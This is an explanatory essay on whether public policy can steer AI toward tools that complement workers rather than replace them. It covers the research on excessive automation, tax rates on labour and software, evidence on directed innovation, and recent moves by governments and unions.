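If tools that assist workers were worth more than tools that replace them, someone should be able to make money by selling them. The case for steering AI therefore needs a reason why markets produce the wrong tools, and a policy that would lead to better ones. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, questions whether such a reason exists. It is much less obvious what AI companies are failing to pay for than it was with polluters, who plainly did not pay for the damage they did.

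### Why firms might automate too much

The best-documented answer is that managers have a reason to automate the jobs of workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, even when the machine is a waste of resources. Economists call the extra pay a rent. It can come from a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer's decision to pay well so that staff work hard and stay.

A hypothetical factory worker earns $27 an hour. Her best alternative job pays $20, which is also the value of what she would produce there. A machine can do her factory job for $24 an hour. If the owner installs it, the owner saves $3 an hour and the worker loses $7, so their combined income falls by $4. If the factory had paid her $20, the owner would not have bought the machine.

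*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) estimated how often this happened in the United States between 1980 and 2016. On average, automation pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives, as in the example. The cost savings raised productivity by 3% over the period, but automating the wrong jobs cancelled 60 to 90% of that, leaving a net gain of 0.3 to 1.3%.

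As evidence, they compared workers within groups of similar age, education and background. In the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect to find people with unusually good jobs. They also estimated rents from how much pay workers lost after a layoff and how rarely workers quit. These measures are indirect, and a high wage can also reflect skills that the data do not record. The study period also ended before companies had language models, so the estimates are evidence of wasteful automation in the past but do not show whether firms are using AI the same way.

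There is less evidence about AI developers. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the leading companies have become good at building and selling automation software, and may worry that a different product would reduce its sales. Start-ups face similar pressure because many build on the large companies' platforms and hope to sell to them. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn new skills. These obstacles need not be permanent. The economists accept that the market might correct itself if pro-worker tools are more profitable, but that could take longer than workers who have lost their jobs can wait.

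Employers also leave some costs of layoffs to others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models one of these costs, the sales that businesses lose when workers laid off by other businesses spend less. In a version with ten firms, AI does a $100 task for $30, and each automated task cuts workers' spending across the ten firms by a total of $35. The firm that automates the task saves $70 and loses a tenth of those sales, or $3.50, so it gains $66.50. The other nine firms lose $31.50, so the ten together gain only $35.

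In the model, fitting AI into a business gets harder with each task, so firms eventually stop automating. But with these numbers, they automate 1.9 times as much as would maximise their combined profits. They do this even if they know it lowers those profits, because each firm does better by automating, no matter what the others do. A basic income would not solve the problem, since it does not change what a firm saves by automating one more task. A tax of $31.50 per automated task would solve it.

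This theory does not include an estimate of how large the effect is. In its basic version, owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. In practice, some of that money pays for things like data centres, whose builders then spend their wages. A central bank can also cut interest rates when demand is weak. The model would matter most if many people lost work at once and stayed poorer for years, which has not yet happened.

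### The nine proposals

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson suggest nine directions for American policy. Four would influence the technology directly, through government purchasing, funding and expertise. The other five would change the incentives of companies and workers. Only some of the proposals would require officials to judge which tools are good for workers.

| Proposal | What the government would do | Would officials have to judge tools? |
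|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Buy and pay for AI that supports staff | Yes |
| Expertise in government | Hire specialists to advise agencies | Yes, but with better advice |
| Grants | Fund research on how people and AI can work together | Only broad areas of research |
| Prizes | Reward the best of several competing designs | Yes, when they write the rules |
| Tax | Tax labour and software more equally | No |
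| Competition | Restrict mergers and predatory pricing | No |
| Worker voice | Give workers and unions a say in how employers use AI | Mostly not |
| Workers' expertise | Give people rights over work used to train AI | No |
| Licensing | Let less qualified staff do more with AI's help | They would judge whether the care or service is safe |

Health care and education are the most practical places to start because the government already pays for much of both. Public insurance covered 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, and public money makes up 92% of spending on schools. For example, Medicare, the public insurance for older people, could pay for more care by nurse practitioners who use AI.

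One precedent is a 2009 law that rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that did not. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that public money can spread a technology fast, but it is a less encouraging example of improving work, since many doctors have complained ever since about how long they spend typing.

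Federal research grants are small compared with private investment in AI. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, which the three economists call "surely enough money to move the needle". In 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a partnership worth up to $100 billion, more than thirty years of federal spending at that rate. The government cannot compete with these companies to train the largest models, but it could pay for research that they neglect, such as how to design an assistant so that people notice its mistakes and keep learning. This research would cost much less, and the experiments on people working with AI suggest that much of it remains to be done.

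Their model for prizes is DARPA, the American military's research agency, which has run contests between rival teams. Its best-known contests, in the 2000s, were for driverless vehicles, and they helped start an industry that now automates taxi driving. Competitors build what a prize's rules reward, so if a contest for teaching software counted only pupils' test scores, the winner might be a program that needs no teacher. The three economists worry instead that American politicians may not tolerate paying for a system in which most competitors fail, as they do in China.

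Some of the incentive proposals conflict. Stronger unions could give workers a say in which machines their employer buys, but they could also win higher pay, which by Acemoglu and Restrepo's reasoning gives employers more reason to automate those workers' jobs. Managers in conflict with a union may also automate partly to weaken it. So a union may speed up the replacement of its members if it bargains only over wages, but has a chance of preventing it if it also bargains over technology.

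Looser licensing would instead weaken the incentive to automate. If nurse practitioners could do more of what doctors do, doctors would earn smaller rents, and hospitals would save less by replacing them with software. Doctors would still lose some pay, as they would under automation, but patients would probably pay less, since research generally finds that licensing raises prices and has at best mixed effects on quality.

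Rights over expertise would help people whose work trains the systems that compete with them. A right to payment would have paid the customer-support agents whose conversations trained the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. It would also have made the assistant more expensive for the beginners it helped most, because tools that assist workers need records of skilled work as much as tools that replace them do.

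Competition policy is the hardest to judge. Blocking mergers would leave more room for new AI developers, but those developers might also sell automation if customers want it. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, more competition among the employers who buy AI makes excessive automation worse, because each employer bears a smaller share of the demand lost when it replaces workers.

### Taxes on people and software

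Tax is the clearest case of a distortion that governments created. MIT Sloan puts US tax rates at roughly 25% on labour and 5% on capital such as equipment and software. At those rates, if a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and a program can do it for $110, the program is cheaper after tax.

| | Cost before tax | Tax | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | $100 | $25 | $125 |
| Software | $110 | $5.50 | $115.50 |

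The firm buys the software and saves $9.50, although the task now uses $10 more in resources. It would buy any program that cost less than about $119. If both tax rates were 15%, the worker would cost $115 and the software $126.50, so the firm would keep the worker. The example is simplified, because real taxes on capital apply to an investment's return, not its price.

Actual US tax rates have moved in software's favour. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate the effective tax on labour at 25.5 to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half the decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of an investment sooner.

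They then calculated what the rates should be, and what would happen if the government added a tax on automation instead. An automation tax is narrower than a tax on capital. It discourages a firm from giving a machine a task that a person could do almost as cheaply, but not from buying better machines for tasks that machines already do well.

| Policy, compared with the tax system of the 2010s | Employment | Labour share |
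|---|---|---|
| Labour tax of 18.22% and capital tax of 26.65% | Up 4.02% | Up 0.78 points |
| Automation tax of 10.15%, other taxes unchanged | Up 1.14% | Up 1.93 points |
| Automation tax of 12.9%, capital tax cut from 10% to 8.39% | Up 1.59% | Up 2.44 points |

The employment gains are large for a change in tax rates. The overall benefit is smaller, equal to about 0.4% of consumption for the first policy, partly because people give up free time when they work more.

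These results depend heavily on how investors respond to tax. Governments usually do best to set the lowest taxes on whatever shrinks most when taxed. The calculation assumes that capital and labour shrink by similar amounts. In comments published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick cited estimates in which capital responds about ten times as strongly or more, and Lawrence Katz of Harvard noted that investors can easily move their money abroad. If they are right, a 27% tax on capital could drive away a lot of investment that workers need. Zwick still thought it relatively uncontroversial that taxes on capital had fallen.

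Taxes on investment in software and equipment have since fallen again. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of software and equipment in the year they buy them. According to the IRS (2026), this applies to eligible property acquired after 19 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how much of the return on a new corporate investment goes to tax.

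| Corporate investment | Before the 2025 act | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Training in skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |

A negative rate is a net subsidy. The 1.8% does not show a fall from the 2020 paper's 5%, because the methods differ. The act also made the 2017 income tax cuts permanent, but those were already in effect in 2025, so taxes on work changed much less.

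A firm that spends $10,000 teaching an employee its own procedures now gets almost the same tax treatment as one that spends it on software, which complicates the claim that the tax code favours machines over skills. The difference comes later, when the trained employee's wages are taxed every year. The research subsidy is large and applies to any kind of AI, so Congress could use it to favour research on tools for workers without creating a new programme.

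The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, defends immediate deductions by arguing that they help businesses grow and hire. That is plausible when the investment needs a worker, as a van needs a driver. The effect may not be large in either direction, since the Congressional Research Service expects the new deductions to raise business investment by only about 1.4%. They may matter even less to employers that rent AI by the month, because firms can already deduct subscription fees in the year they pay them. The main direct benefit goes to the companies that buy the chips.

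### How inventors respond to prices

Taxes change what firms buy, but steering AI also requires changing what developers invent. The best evidence that this can happen comes from the car industry. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) analyzes several decades of the industry's patents across 80 countries. Firms that faced higher tax-inclusive fuel prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology.

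They also found that firms tended to keep inventing the same kinds of technology as before. This supports the worry that AI developers who already specialise in automation will continue to do so. It also suggests that redirecting them would be cheaper now than after another decade of building the same products.

*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) examined how wages affect innovation by makers of industrial machinery. It followed 3,236 firms from 1997 to 2011 and identified automation patents by looking for technical categories in which words such as "robot" were common. Machine makers sell to many countries, which made it possible to compare firms whose customers faced different changes in wages. When low-skilled workers became 1% more expensive for a firm's customers, the firm produced 2 to 5% more automation patents about two years later.

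Cheaper labour led firms to invent less automation technology. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany introduced the Hartz labour market reforms, which economists credit with lowering labour costs. Foreign firms that sold more to Germany then produced fewer automation inventions than those that sold less. If the relationship holds for taxes too, a tax cut that made low-skilled workers 5% cheaper to employ would reduce automation patents by roughly 10 to 23%.

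But the same firms' other machinery inventions did not respond to wages. In the car industry, clean inventions rose as dirty ones fell, whereas here automation inventions fell without a measurable rise in other kinds. The study is therefore good evidence that governments can slow automation, but much weaker evidence that inventors would turn to tools for workers instead. It also concerns machines sold for particular jobs. A language model's developer can earn money from thousands of uses at once, so the cost of one kind of labour may influence the developer less.

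Nain and Wang (2025) conclude that minimum wage increases, though meant to help workers, make low-skilled jobs more vulnerable to automation. A payroll tax cut avoids this problem because it can make workers cheaper to employ without reducing their take-home pay. But American payroll taxes fund pensions and health care for older people, so the government would have to find that money elsewhere.

### Whether officials can pick the right tools

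An automation tax lacks the simple measure that a fuel tax has. With a fuel tax, officials measure the fuel, and drivers and carmakers work out how to use less of it, so no one has to certify an engine as clean. In his comment on the tax paper, Katz pointed out that the tax authorities can tell software from a building, but that some software displaces workers and some makes them more productive. Firms would have a strong incentive to describe software that displaces workers as software that makes them more productive.

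Even an honest and well-informed official could tax the wrong technology. Katz's example was the driverless long-haul lorry, which an official might tax because it seems to replace drivers for little gain. The lorry might also make transport so much cheaper that small producers of fresh food could sell to distant cities, which would create work in warehouses and local delivery. Taxing firms that cut staff would not solve the problem either, because firms hire and fire for many other reasons. Katz thought it more practical to subsidise the wages of workers at risk. AEI's post argues more broadly that planners lack the knowledge to pick winning technologies, and recommends training, competition and a stronger safety net instead.

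General-purpose models make the sorting even harder. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey options including taxes on AI services and on particular AI activities, and discuss problems such as measurement, who ends up paying, and activity moving out of a tax's reach. Under a tax on each use of a language model, for example, a teacher planning lessons would pay as much as a call centre replacing its staff if both used the same amount of computing. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, ask when to tax AI in general, which avoids the need to sort tools. In their model, the time to tax AI is when people who do mental work start to consider switching to manual jobs. A government could at least look for signs of that in surveys.

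Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson concede that it is hard to target work that complements people "in the abstract", so they start with particular sectors. A school authority, for example, can ask for software that suggests how to group pupils and leaves the decision to the teacher, try it in fifty schools, and drop it if teachers find it useless. It can do this without predicting how the software will affect teachers' pay across the country. That would be a reasonable way to buy good tools, though it would not guarantee that teachers earn more.

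Foreign competition limits what any one country can do. Katz cited research on France by Philippe Aghion and others, who found that automation increased employment in industries exposed to international competition, even for less skilled workers, but not in other industries. A French factory that doesn't automate may lose customers to a German one that does. Health care, schools and building work face little foreign competition, so governments can influence AI in those sectors at much lower risk.

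Policy can also influence inventors abroad. The firms that cut back on automation after Germany's Hartz reforms were foreign firms responding to conditions in the German market, where they sold their products. The United States is a much larger market, so its hospitals and schools could influence developers in other countries. These buyers would have less influence over a developer that sells mainly to factories in its own country.

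### What governments and unions have done so far

The "We Must Act Now" statement of 13 July 2026 shows how much support there is for the general idea of steering AI. Brynjolfsson organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The four-sentence statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity, then calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI.

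People who agree on little else signed the statement. Axios lists Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and former officials such as Gina Raimondo. The law firm CMS (2026) also lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Axios attributes the broad support to the statement's "tight and vague" wording. It names no tax, law or programme, so someone who wants to tax automation and someone who only wants better worker training can both sign it.

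The organisers' comments show that the statement leaves room for different aims. In the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Brynjolfsson repeats his call for AI that complements people instead of imitating them. Agrawal, who had argued together with Gans and Goldfarb that imitating an expert can help everyone else, talks about redesigning political and economic systems to share the wealth. Acemoglu used his signature to attack AGI, which he described to his followers as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

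More than a year earlier, at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had made a similar promise that the Trump administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", and he presented AI as a source of jobs. The administration's AI Action Plan that July proposed more training in AI skills and a research centre to study AI's effects on work. These measures could help people adapt to AI, but they do little to change which tools companies build. The tax act of the same month probably influenced those choices more, by making software and equipment cheaper to buy.

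States have gone further in a few occupations. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy but allowed licensed therapists to use it for administrative work and other support. Legislators could distinguish replacing an expert from assisting one without forecasting wages because therapy, unlike most jobs, already has a licensing system that defines who may do what. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a more general bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people.

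Unions have won some of the most specific rules. The agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 lets writers use AI if the studio consents, but studios cannot require them to use it and must tell them when material they are given came from AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that kept a ban on fully automated port machinery.

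The writers' contract leaves room for a tool that makes their skills more valuable and lets them choose whether to use it. The dockworkers' contract keeps out a type of machine, which protects existing jobs but gives nobody a reason to invent better equipment for dockworkers. Both groups could bargain because they could shut down an industry by striking. A 22-year-old who is never hired has no contract to negotiate, and people like her are mostly the ones losing out in the payroll data.
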